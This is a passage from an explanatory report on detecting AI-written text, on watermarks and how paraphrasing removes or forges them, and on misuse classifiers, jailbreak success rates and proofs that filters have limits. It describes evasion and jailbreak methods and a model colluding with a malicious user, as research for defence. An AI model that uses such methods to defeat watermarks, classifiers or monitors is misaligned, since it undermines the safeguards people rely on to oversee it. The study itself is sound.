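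The rank correlation between the two detectors' scores, which would be 1 if they put the passages in the same order, also fell from above 0.7 to below 0.2. Pangram's average score had dropped to about 0.03, so the remaining differences between its scores were mostly noise. In such a case, a school that checks a suspicious essay with a second detector would learn almost nothing from it.

Whether evaders keep this advantage depends on whether they or the detector developers updated their tools most recently. Wang and colleagues analyzed an October 2026 ranking in which seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. The average probability that a text was human ranged from 0.13 for the least successful humanizer to 0.96 for the most successful. The least successful has the same name as the humanizer that beat both detectors in the study of abstracts. The texts, settings and detectors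 differed, so the comparison proves little, but the result is what one would expect if some detector developers had caught up.

Humanizing can also damage the text. The 11 humanizers each changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%. Someone who needs an accurate text would have to check it line by line, though a student who only wants a passing grade may not care. Wang and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a humanizer evaded detection and how much it damaged the text.

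AI can also reword what a person has written, and many detectors miss this. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started from 1,800 human texts and used four small open models. They set Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to a false positive rate of 1%.

| Text | Caught by Fast-DetectGPT | Caught by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an AI | 91% | 94% |
| Written by an AI, then reworded by the same AI | 78% | 83% |
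| Written by a person, then reworded by an AI | 31% | 15% |

Wang and colleagues likewise found that these two detectors could barely tell human originals from AI rewordings on 92 government passages. They also asked a general-purpose model named Jev who had produced each text, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. But at the natural threshold of 0.5, it labeled 24% of the human originals as AI.

Commercial classifiers can be much better at this. In the study of abstracts, Pangram distinguished original 2013–2015 abstracts from lightly AI-edited versions with an AUROC of 0.98. This may not count as a success, because the ideas in the edited abstracts still came from the human authors.

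### Texts that a person and an AI wrote together

Perrone and Romano distinguish the source of a text's content from the source of its wording. Detectors respond mainly to wording, while rules against cheating are often about content. GPTZero's "AI written" category explicitly includes human text that an AI has rewritten, so a student who had a chatbot polish their own argument can receive the same verdict as one who did no work.

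In everyday use, human and AI writing mix closely. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues recruited 99 people to write in an editor that recorded every change and every request to an AI. In the resulting 362 texts, about half the words came from an AI on average, and authorship switched 23 times in a text of some 460 words. A detector's measured error rate on such texts depends on how much AI writing a text can contain before it counts as AI-written. A text that is 30% AI counts as AI-written if the limit is 10% and as human if the limit is 50%.

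Dycke and colleagues tested detectors under several such definitions. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of AI cases a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right, and is 1 for a perfect detector. GPTZero scored 0.91 and Pangram 0.93 at judging whether an AI had written at least half of a document. Both scored about 0.25 when the rule allowed AI only for polishing the language and they had to find the sentences that broke it. Scores were about 0.44 under a rule against letting the AI supply key ideas or answer the assignment directly. The finished sentence often doesn't show what the writer asked the AI to do, so better training on finished texts may not help much.

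Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could allow for permitted AI help by setting a very low cap on false positives, since lightly assisted writing would then probably not be flagged. The study of abstracts gives reason to doubt this, because raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of lightly edited recent abstracts it flagged from 85% to 80%. Those edits went beyond grammar corrections, so writers who use AI only to correct grammar might still avoid being flagged at a stricter threshold.

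### Estimating AI use and accusing a person

Detectors are most useful for estimating how much AI writing a large collection contains, because one can correct the total for known error rates. If a share p of the texts is AI-written, the share a detector flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Solving for p gives:

p = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged 29.4% of essays at its strictest setting. Given a false positive rate of 0.2%, about 29% of the essays were AI-written if the detector caught every AI-written essay, and about 37% if it caught only 80% of them. Nobody knows what share it caught, since some applicants may have disguised their essays, but 29% is a reasonable minimum. Although the program had banned AI, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 46%. Either figure is high enough to show that the ban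 was not working.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, used the AI-text detector Pangram to check the web pages that four AI search engines cited when answering 712 questions. Pangram classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated.

Such estimates assume that detectors falsely flag today's human writing as rarely as they flagged writing from before ChatGPT, which is hard to verify. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 15% of those from 2023 to 2025, with rates of 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Some of the increase probably reflects AI use, and some may come from people picking up the style of the AI text they read.

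Accusing one person is riskier, even when the flag is probably right. AI use was so common among the 2025 admissions essays that fewer than one flag in 100 would have been wrong if the old false positive rate still applied. But if each essay has a 0.2% chance of a false flag, a student who writes 40 essays over a degree without using AI has about an 8% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

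Several flagged texts by the same writer are stronger evidence of AI use than one. Counting "mixed" verdicts as flags, a looser setting, yields enough mistakes in the admissions data to show how they were distributed. At this setting, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.4% of essays from 2020. If those mistakes were random, 6.8% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one, and the actual figure was 6.3%. So false flags were not concentrated among a few writers, and two or three flags on the same person's work would rarely be due to chance.

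A flag from an AI detector does not show whether the writer broke a rule. The flag is also hard to contest because the detector gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can identify the copied source.

People would still suspect that some text was AI-written if they gave up detectors. Five admissions officers who judged essays by eye had an AUROC of only 0.70, and they gave lower marks to essays they believed to be AI-written. A detector's flag is better evidence than a reader's hunch, and it can justify asking the writer about the text. Penalizing the writer requires evidence beyond the finished wording, such as drafts, supervised writing or a watermark.

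## Watermarks in AI output

The detectors described so far look for habits that a model happens to have. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer deliberately adds to a model's output during generation, so that someone with the right key can test for it later. Marked text differs from human text even when it reads naturally, so the premise that the two resemble each other is false when the model produces the text. An evader has to change the text afterwards to remove the difference.

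### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that many later watermarks build on. A language model produces one token at a time, and before each choice it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermark changes these scores slightly:

1. A program converts the previous token into a number, usually with the help of a secret key, and feeds that number to a random number generator as its seed.
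2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example of equal size.
3. The program adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token as usual.

Setting δ to 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If the two were equally likely before, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. But if a red token had a probability of 99.9%, the model still picks it 99.3% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices that make little difference to the reader.

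Detection doesn't require the model. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. A person writing without the key lands on green about as often as chance predicts, and the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has a z of about 4.2. The detector flags it because Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. If somebody rewrites the text and 112 green tokens remain, z falls to about 1.7. Roughly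 one unmarked text in 22 scores that high, and the detector doesn't flag the rewritten text.

As with other detectors, longer text makes detection easier. A rewritten document of 1,200 tokens with the same 56% share of green tokens would again have a z of about 4.2.

In an experiment with a small model, marked passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The passages it missed were mainly predictable ones, such as text the model had memorized. Because each token's color depends on the token before it, changing one token can affect the color of two. An average passage here would drop below the detection threshold once edits had affected the colors of a little over half its tokens.

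A watermark's main advantage over an ordinary AI-text detector is that the developer can calculate the false positive rate in advance. Because the lists are random, the rate should depend little on a writer's vocabulary or command of English, and it should stay the same even if people start to write more like AI.

A repeated phrase can distort the calculation by counting as green every time, so a good detector counts each combination of tokens only once. The bell curve behind z is also an approximation, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the real false positive rate at 200 tokens was higher than the stated one. A key may also happen to favor common phrases, so in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Fernandez, Sander and colleagues tried 50 keys on unmarked text and kept the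 one whose results came closest to theory.

With such precautions, watermark detectors can have far lower error rates than the detectors in the previous section. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a green-list detector that flagged six of a million unmarked texts and caught 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens. If an AI wrote 1% of the essays, as in the earlier example, about 99.9% of this detector's flags would be correct, compared with 16% for the detector in that example. This assumes that every AI essay carries the mark and that nobody has edited those essays.

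### SynthID-Text and undetectable watermarks

The green-list method makes some words more likely than the probabilities the model assigned, which can lower quality. Another family of watermarks, which goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, avoids this by keeping the model's probabilities and changing only the source of the randomness used to choose each word. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, belongs to this family.

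SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The model draws a number of candidates from its own probabilities, so likely tokens can appear several times. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score for every round, for example 0 or 1. Candidates are paired, the one with the higher score advances, and ties are broken at random. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins with the same probability the model gave it.

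The detector uses the key to recompute the score of each token in a text. In unmarked text, the scores average one half. When two different tokens compete in a tournament round, the winner has a score of 1 three quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both tokens do. When both candidates are the same token, the winner has a score of 1 only half of the time, as in unmarked text, so the round adds no watermark signal.

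This kind of watermark is therefore weak wherever there is only one good way to continue. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text and gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where the watermark has nothing to act on. Code, factual passages and short texts carry a weaker signal for the same reason. Fernandez and colleagues had models add a watermark by rewording existing material, and found that most methods worked poorly on code because the result still had to run.

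Watermarking seems to have very little effect on quality. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An observer without the key might still notice such a watermark. The key pushes the next choice the same way whenever the same few tokens come before it, so the pattern could show up in a large enough collection of answers. The cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a watermark in 2023 that rules this out. The model writes normally until its text contains so much randomness that the same stretch will practically never occur again. The program then combines that stretch with the key to determine the choices that follow. A detector with the key tries each stretch of the text as a possible starting point.

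Without the key, the marked output is computationally indistinguishable from the model's ordinary output, even after any feasible number of queries. The watermark therefore does no noticeable harm to quality, and nobody can find it by studying the output. An evader can still destroy the signal without seeing it, and in this scheme the detector needs the starting stretch to survive intact. Christ and Gunn later added error-correcting codes, which repeat information in a structured way so that some of it can be lost.

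### Why no watermark can survive everything

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any watermark could withstand a determined attacker. They call a watermark weak if it survives only specified changes, such as the replacement of a limited number of words. A strong watermark is one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the text significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

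1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the original request.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that keep the quality up reasonably often, and a chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The proof treats all the good answers as a network, in which two answers are linked if one small change turns one into the other. The attacker starts from the marked text, tries a random change, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the resulting text hardly depends on the starting text. The attacker also chooses the changes without using the watermark key, so the detector flags the final text only about as often as it flags text written without the model. The developer can't fix this by making the detector flag a larger share of the good answers, because people write good answers too and the false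 positive rate would rise.

The simplest version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about 50%, because its assumptions cover only watermarked texts of at least median quality. A fuller version brings the rate close to 100% minus the false positive rate.

The attacker in this proof never sees the detector's verdicts and doesn't know which watermark the developer used. The proof therefore doesn't need the premise that attackers get feedback from the detector, which seemed essential to the pessimists' argument. The new text also doesn't have to mean the same as the old one, so resemblance is easier to achieve than one might think. If the task is to write an essay, any other essay that would get the same grade will do.

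The theorem's practical importance depends on how well its assumptions describe real evaders. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is no harder than writing one, so an attacker could use the marked model itself as the judge. This is plausible for a school essay or a social media post, but less so when quality depends on facts the attacker cannot check, because a wrong dose or legal citation can read as well as the right one.

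The second assumption fails for some tasks, such as a calculation with only one correct answer, but a watermark fails there too because it also needs several good answers to choose from. It is harder to determine how long the walk takes. The theorem's estimate depends on how quickly the walk loses its connection to the starting point, which could take very many steps for real text.

The experiments stopped earlier, when the average z-score was no longer distinguishable from chance at the 5% level. For green-list text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, as an independent judge, rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, at −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. A single text with a z-score of 1.6 would pass any strict detector. But ten such texts from the same person would have a combined z-score of about 5, so an attacker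 who publishes often would need to weaken the watermark further in each text.

Someone who already has an equally good unmarked model has no reason to use the marked one. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the small model that proposed the changes could have written the text itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked text to the small model's own in every comparison. But GPT-3.5 helped to judge quality during the attack, and it wrote better than the marked model, Llama 2, so the experiment doesn't quite show that a weak attacker can remove the mark from a strong model's work. The theorem matters most for tasks where the marked model writes better than any unmarked one and the attacker can still recognize good work.

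### What paraphrasing does in practice

A single paraphrase removes most watermarks, so ordinary evaders don't need a long random walk. *RMCW* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four watermarking methods on 500-token texts from a Llama 3.1 model. One was the paper's own method, which uses an error-correcting code designed to survive deletions. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

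| Watermark | Unaltered | Random deletions | Synonyms swapped in | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.7% | 98.2% | 69.5% | 12.2% |
| Aaronson's method | 98.9% | 79.1% | 21.1% | 10.1% |
| Christ and Gunn's code | 95.0% | 55.2% | 29.9% | 8.4% |
| The new code | 99.8% | 90.0% | 86.6% | 8.3% |

Some of the methods withstand light editing much better than others, but paraphrasing defeats all of them. Loosening the detection threshold would not help much, because the AUROC after paraphrasing was between 0.33 and 0.54, and guessing would score 0.5.

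In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues reported that repeated paraphrasing cut detection of a green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%. Newer schemes withstand other kinds of editing better but remain vulnerable to paraphrasing.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found much the same at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Rephrasing by a model with no information about the key removed between 70% and 95% of the marks, depending on the watermark. Replacing a tenth of the words removed between 1.5% and 34%.

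Paraphrasing usually lowers quality only modestly, though researchers have measured the loss in ways that could miss serious mistakes. Milis and colleagues used an automatic similarity score, where 0 means no change from the original, and rephrasing averaged 0.054. A wrong number may barely change this score. Human raters in the 2023 study gave 89% of paraphrased passages a high mark for grammar and general quality, but only 70% a high mark for preserving the content. That would be good enough for spam and perhaps for a homework essay, but in a technical report, the author would have to check the facts again.

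Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that text leaves much less room than an image for changes that nobody notices. The measurements support the title's prediction when the whole text is rephrased, but deleting or replacing only a few words often fails to remove the watermark.

### Forged watermarks

Forgery, the opposite of removal, makes text that the model never wrote look watermarked. A forger could get an honest writer accused of cheating or make a developer appear responsible for a defamatory post. The calculated false positive rate gives no protection against forgery, because it applies only to people who write without any information about the key.

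Robust watermarks, which survive small edits, make one kind of forgery easier. Someone can take a genuine marked text, change a name or reverse a claim, and leave the mark in place. The detector still identifies the text as the model's, which is correct for most of the words but not for the altered statement.

Forging a mark on entirely new text is harder. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone can learn enough about a green-list watermark from a model's answers to write text that the detector flags. Milis and colleagues found that how well this works depends on how many preceding tokens the key combines with each choice. Attacks that learned from collected outputs forged the mark on most texts when the key used two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when it used three. Using more tokens also means that ordinary editing removes the mark faster, because each changed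 word disturbs the scores of more of the words after it.

### Should everyone be able to test for the mark?

Developers have mostly kept their detectors private. A public detector would let a teacher, an editor or a social network check a text without asking the developer, but it would also give evaders feedback they don't get when the key is secret. Milis and colleagues measured how much this feedback helps by giving attackers no detector, a detector that answers only yes or no, or one that reveals the score of every token. The tests covered four watermarks, all attacked by rephrasing.

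| What the attacker can see | Marks removed | Marks forged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 0–0.4% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 81–99% | 0.3–1.1% |
| Scores for every token | 99.5–100% | 6–79% |

With a yes-or-no detector, evaders can see when to stop editing, so they change the text less and succeed somewhat more often. Such a detector hardly helps forgers who rephrase. A detector that reveals every score makes removal almost certain and forgery practical, so developers should not publish one.

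Milis and colleagues propose a compromise with two keys. At each token, the program picks one at random, and the developer publishes a detector for only one of them. An attacker who uses the public detector changes the public score much more than the private one, and the developer can look for that imbalance.

The protection is incomplete. Attackers who knew about the second test and could see the public token scores kept the imbalance small, and their best forgeries passed both tests about 45% of the time. Their best removal attack succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 81% for plain rephrasing without a detector. When the public detector gave only a yes-or-no verdict, attackers removed the mark about as often as they could without the detector. The two-key design therefore seems safest if the public detector reveals only that verdict.

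Opening up detection can also help a newspaper or company that wants to check a confidential document without showing it to the developer, and that may not trust the developer to answer honestly. Luan and colleagues designed their system for this case. The developer commits to a key in advance. The person checking the text mathematically disguises each token and its context before sending them, and the developer's server applies the key to the disguised versions, so the developer doesn't learn the originals. The server returns the result with a proof that it used the promised key, and the person checking removes the disguise and counts the green tokens. The proof prevents the developer from passing off a false result, though the developer can still refuse to answer.

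A detector that gives exact answers about individual tokens also helps forgers. Luan and colleagues used detector feedback to construct text that fooled all three green-list detectors they tested. A positive result is therefore good evidence only if whoever produced the text could not consult the detector while writing it.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, only certain groups can currently test text for Claude's watermark, including regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and some companies. This restriction has hindered people who sell or share removal tools. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, reported that one tool had received more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, within days of the announcement. But according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s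 Claude update* (2026), nobody could verify that any of the tools worked. Many removed hidden characters or file data, which does not affect a watermark in the choice of words.

A user who relies on such a tool may hand in a text that still carries the mark. Even someone who has the text rephrased can't be sure the mark is gone. In the tests by Milis and colleagues, between 5% and 30% of rephrased texts were still detectable. Secrecy therefore deters people who would suffer badly from being caught once, but does little to stop a spammer who can tolerate losing some messages.

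### Models that leave no mark

Everything above concerns text from a model whose developer adds a watermark. These methods add the watermark in the program that picks each token, not in the model itself, so anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that define it) can run it with a program that leaves the watermark out. The Llama and Qwen models in these experiments are downloadable, and the researchers chose whether to watermark the output. Google has published its SynthID-Text code, which makes it easier for operators to watermark such models but doesn't force them to.

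Coverage is uneven even among hosted models, which people use through a company's own servers. InfoQ (2026) described text watermarks in Google's Gemini, but only image watermarks for OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic says that other major developers have committed to marking text to comply with European law. Each developer has its own key, so a negative result for one developer's watermark does not rule out another's. Some older Claude models may also not mark text reliably when a user changes the settings that control word choice.

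Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that watermarks can prevent misuse only if all the major models use them. Until then, an evader who can do without the marked models can use an unmarked one instead of attacking the watermark. The absence of a mark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote a text.

A watermark catches people who paste in an answer from a watermarked model and change only a few words. The number of flags in the admissions study suggests there may be many such people. A watermark would give a school stronger evidence than a classifier's score that a particular model had handled the text. But Claude's watermark also appears when Claude translates or heavily edits a person's own work.

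A determined evader can have the text paraphrased or use an unmarked model. Both usually require another AI, which may have a style that a trained classifier can recognize. The evader then has to get past both the watermark detector and the classifier.

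## Classifiers that block misuse

Developers train their chatbots to refuse requests for forbidden help, but jailbreaks often get around that training. Some developers therefore add misuse classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers for forbidden content. This screening is possible because requests and answers pass through the company that runs the chatbot, whereas someone who wants to remove a watermark already has the text and can alter it in private.

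### Building a misuse classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a system that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It takes four steps to build:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", which lists in plain language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the first list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the second includes explaining high-school chemistry.
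2. A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and answers for the categories on both lists.
3. The developer translates and paraphrases these samples and reworks some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier also learns to recognize disguised requests.
4. The classifier trains on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless material that keeps false alarms down.

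The list of allowed content gives the classifier harmless examples similar to the forbidden ones. Without them, the classifier could learn to block anything that mentions chemistry. To cover a new threat, the developer changes the lists and generates new samples.

The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token of an answer, the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and could stop the model mid-sentence.

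Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that unlock detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. A beginner who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers and cannot tell which answers are wrong, so an occasional successful jailbreak is of limited use.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in roughly the same detail as that model.

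However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests with jailbreaks held back from training, it stopped over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The strong result against human attackers came from the prototype, not from this later version with the tolerable refusal rate.

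### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing showed that the two-classifier design could miss answers that look harmless alone but are harmful as replies to a particular request, because neither classifier saw both the request and the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. This raised the compute needed for screening by about half, because a larger classifier now had to read every answer.

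Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute needed by screening in two stages. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead only to a closer look.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, where a classifier built from a small Claude model also scored it. The system then combined the two scores, which works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

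The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a jailbreak that got useful answers to more than five of the forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
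| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak.

The evidence that cost fell is stronger than the evidence that protection improved. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, testers would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but there was about a 12% chance that they would find one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first. A real improvement is therefore likely, although the systems guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and the prize structure during the testing.

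A universal jailbreak may also exist even if paid testers fail to find one. No tester in Anthropic's program fully broke the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Who gets refused by mistake

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in every million requests. If ten of those million requests were attempts to get help with a weapon, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct. A wrongly refused chatbot user loses much less than a wrongly accused student, so a company can accept this many mistaken refusals. But it cannot treat a single refusal as evidence that the user meant harm.

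The average also obscures that these mistakes fall mainly on people who work with pathogens, since most people never ask a chatbot about them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made its model Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because so many of the blocked requests had been false positives. The company kept blocking requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

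Cybersecurity has the same difficulty, because a programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and an attacker has to find it before exploiting it. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers had a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they blocked some requests that might well be harmless.

A virologist and a would-be attacker can send identical requests. The total variation distance between their requests is then 0, so no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. The company can only refuse both, answer both, or find out who is asking.

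### Requests that a weaker filter cannot recognize

Screening is practical only if the classifier needs much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, any filter that runs significantly faster than the model will fail to distinguish some requests that lead to harmful answers from harmless ones. The result assumes that the filter cannot look inside the model, but it holds even if the filter's designer can test the model freely beforehand.

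The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without a set amount of computing. Cryptographers have proposed several designs, whose security depends on unproven assumptions. The theorem relies on the model having enough computing power to uncover something in a request that the filter does not have time to uncover.

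The harmful and harmless requests are computationally indistinguishable to such a filter. The attacker doesn't need to see the filter's verdicts, and retraining the filter on more examples doesn't help as long as it remains much faster than the model. In these respects, the theorem sets a stricter limit on filters than the arms-race argument, which relied on feedback and repeated attempts.

The theorem is much weaker in another respect. The proof constructs a model that handles such requests in the way the attack needs. It shows that request filters cannot protect some possible models, but not whether any commercial model is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum programs that had once seemed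 only a theoretical concern.

Some practical evidence already supports them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes work inspired by the theorem in which researchers got harmful requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots. The "always" in the article's title is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

The theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues doubt that using one would help, since it would cost about as much as the model and the developer would have to make sure that it was safe too. A developer could save money by using the powerful filter only on suspicious requests. But a cheaper filter would have to pick those out, and the theorem applies to that filter if it reads only the requests.

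The theorem also does not apply to filters that read the model's internal activity. If the model has to work out a request's real meaning, some trace of that work may appear in its activations, where a probe could find it. The first stage of Anthropic's 2026 system is a filter of this kind. A probe isn't guaranteed to find the trace, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

The first theorem doesn't apply when a developer checks answers as well as requests, but Ball and colleagues proved a separate result about answers. It covers even filters more powerful than the model, in cases where nobody can tell from an answer whether it will do harm. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. This result seems less worrying for weapon-making instructions, since an expert can usually recognize them. The paper also shows that if a model cooperates with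 a malicious user, for instance by sharing a secret key, even a filter with far more computing power than the model can fail. A classifier therefore offers much less assurance if the developer cannot trust the model.

NIST, the US standards institute, announced a broader proof in June 2026. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, used reasoning from Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that no finite set of guardrails can resist every possible prompt. Like Cohen's proof about viruses, this rules out a perfect detector but doesn't show how hard any particular detector is to beat. Vassilev advises continuing to find and fix weaknesses until a new attack costs more than attackers can spend.

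### Harm assembled from harmless answers

A classifier could classify every exchange correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that a person can divide a forbidden project into parts, ask about each part separately, and put the answers together. They compare this to an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots each perform an innocent task and together poison a human. No robot breaks the rule against harming people, because none knows the whole plan.

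Unlike disguised requests, these questions have answers that are harmless individually, and other people ask them with good intentions. A stricter classifier would have to block those people too. A developer could look for a pattern across a user's conversations, but Glukhov and colleagues note that a user can spread the questions over several accounts or over models from different companies, so that no single company sees the whole pattern.

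As they acknowledge, the method also requires the user to know what the parts are and how they fit together. A model that is allowed to print every letter of the alphabet has, in a sense, supplied the parts of every forbidden text, but this helps only someone who already knows the text. Misuse classifiers are mainly meant to stop beginners from gaining expert abilities, and beginners are the least able to plan how to divide a task this way. The approach would be more useful to a specialist who is missing a few pieces.

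Glukhov and colleagues also proved that a filter that checks only answers cannot reliably determine what they mean, because the meaning can depend on something known only to the person who asked. They note that this strict result does not cover filters that also check the request. Anthropic's move to exchange classifiers, which check the request and answer together, is consistent with this, but checking one exchange at a time does not address harm spread over many exchanges.

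### When an attack gets through

Defenders once had some reason to hope that a successful jailbreak would still produce poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. A beginner could not have relied on answers of that quality.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that the strongest known attack got past the company's deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of test requests and reduced the model's capability by less than 5%. The study concluded that safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a system is safe enough to use, should not rely on jailbreaks making models less capable.

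An attacker who uses this method can get a request past the classifier and still receive a useful answer. But this was the best attack that experts had found, and most of the other 27 attacks in the study almost never got past the classifier.

Ordinary attackers find the best-defended models hard to break. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported combining known jailbreak techniques automatically and testing several hundred thousand prompts on four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

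FAR.AI calls its results a floor on what attackers can achieve, because an expert who learns from each attempt can do much better than its automated search. A cost of $14,000 would discourage a curious amateur, but an organized group could pay it. An attacker who fails with one company's model can also try another's, so a strong classifier on one model does little to reduce the overall danger if an equally capable model is easy to break.

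Getting a single forbidden answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports that in a public contest in November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. In a separate test of whether models would help with biological weapons, 2.9% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker with that success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries and a 95% chance in about 100. These figures cover all of a model's safeguards, including its own refusals.

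### Traces across an account

An attacker who needs many attempts gives the company many chances to notice. Suppose a classifier refuses 0.05% of a harmless user's requests, and that these mistakes occur at random. Someone who sends 1,000 requests then has only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of five or more refusals. An attacker whose attempts mostly fail would reach five refusals almost at once. Counting refusals across an account can therefore be quite a reliable way to tell attackers from harmless users, even if the classifier is unreliable on single requests.

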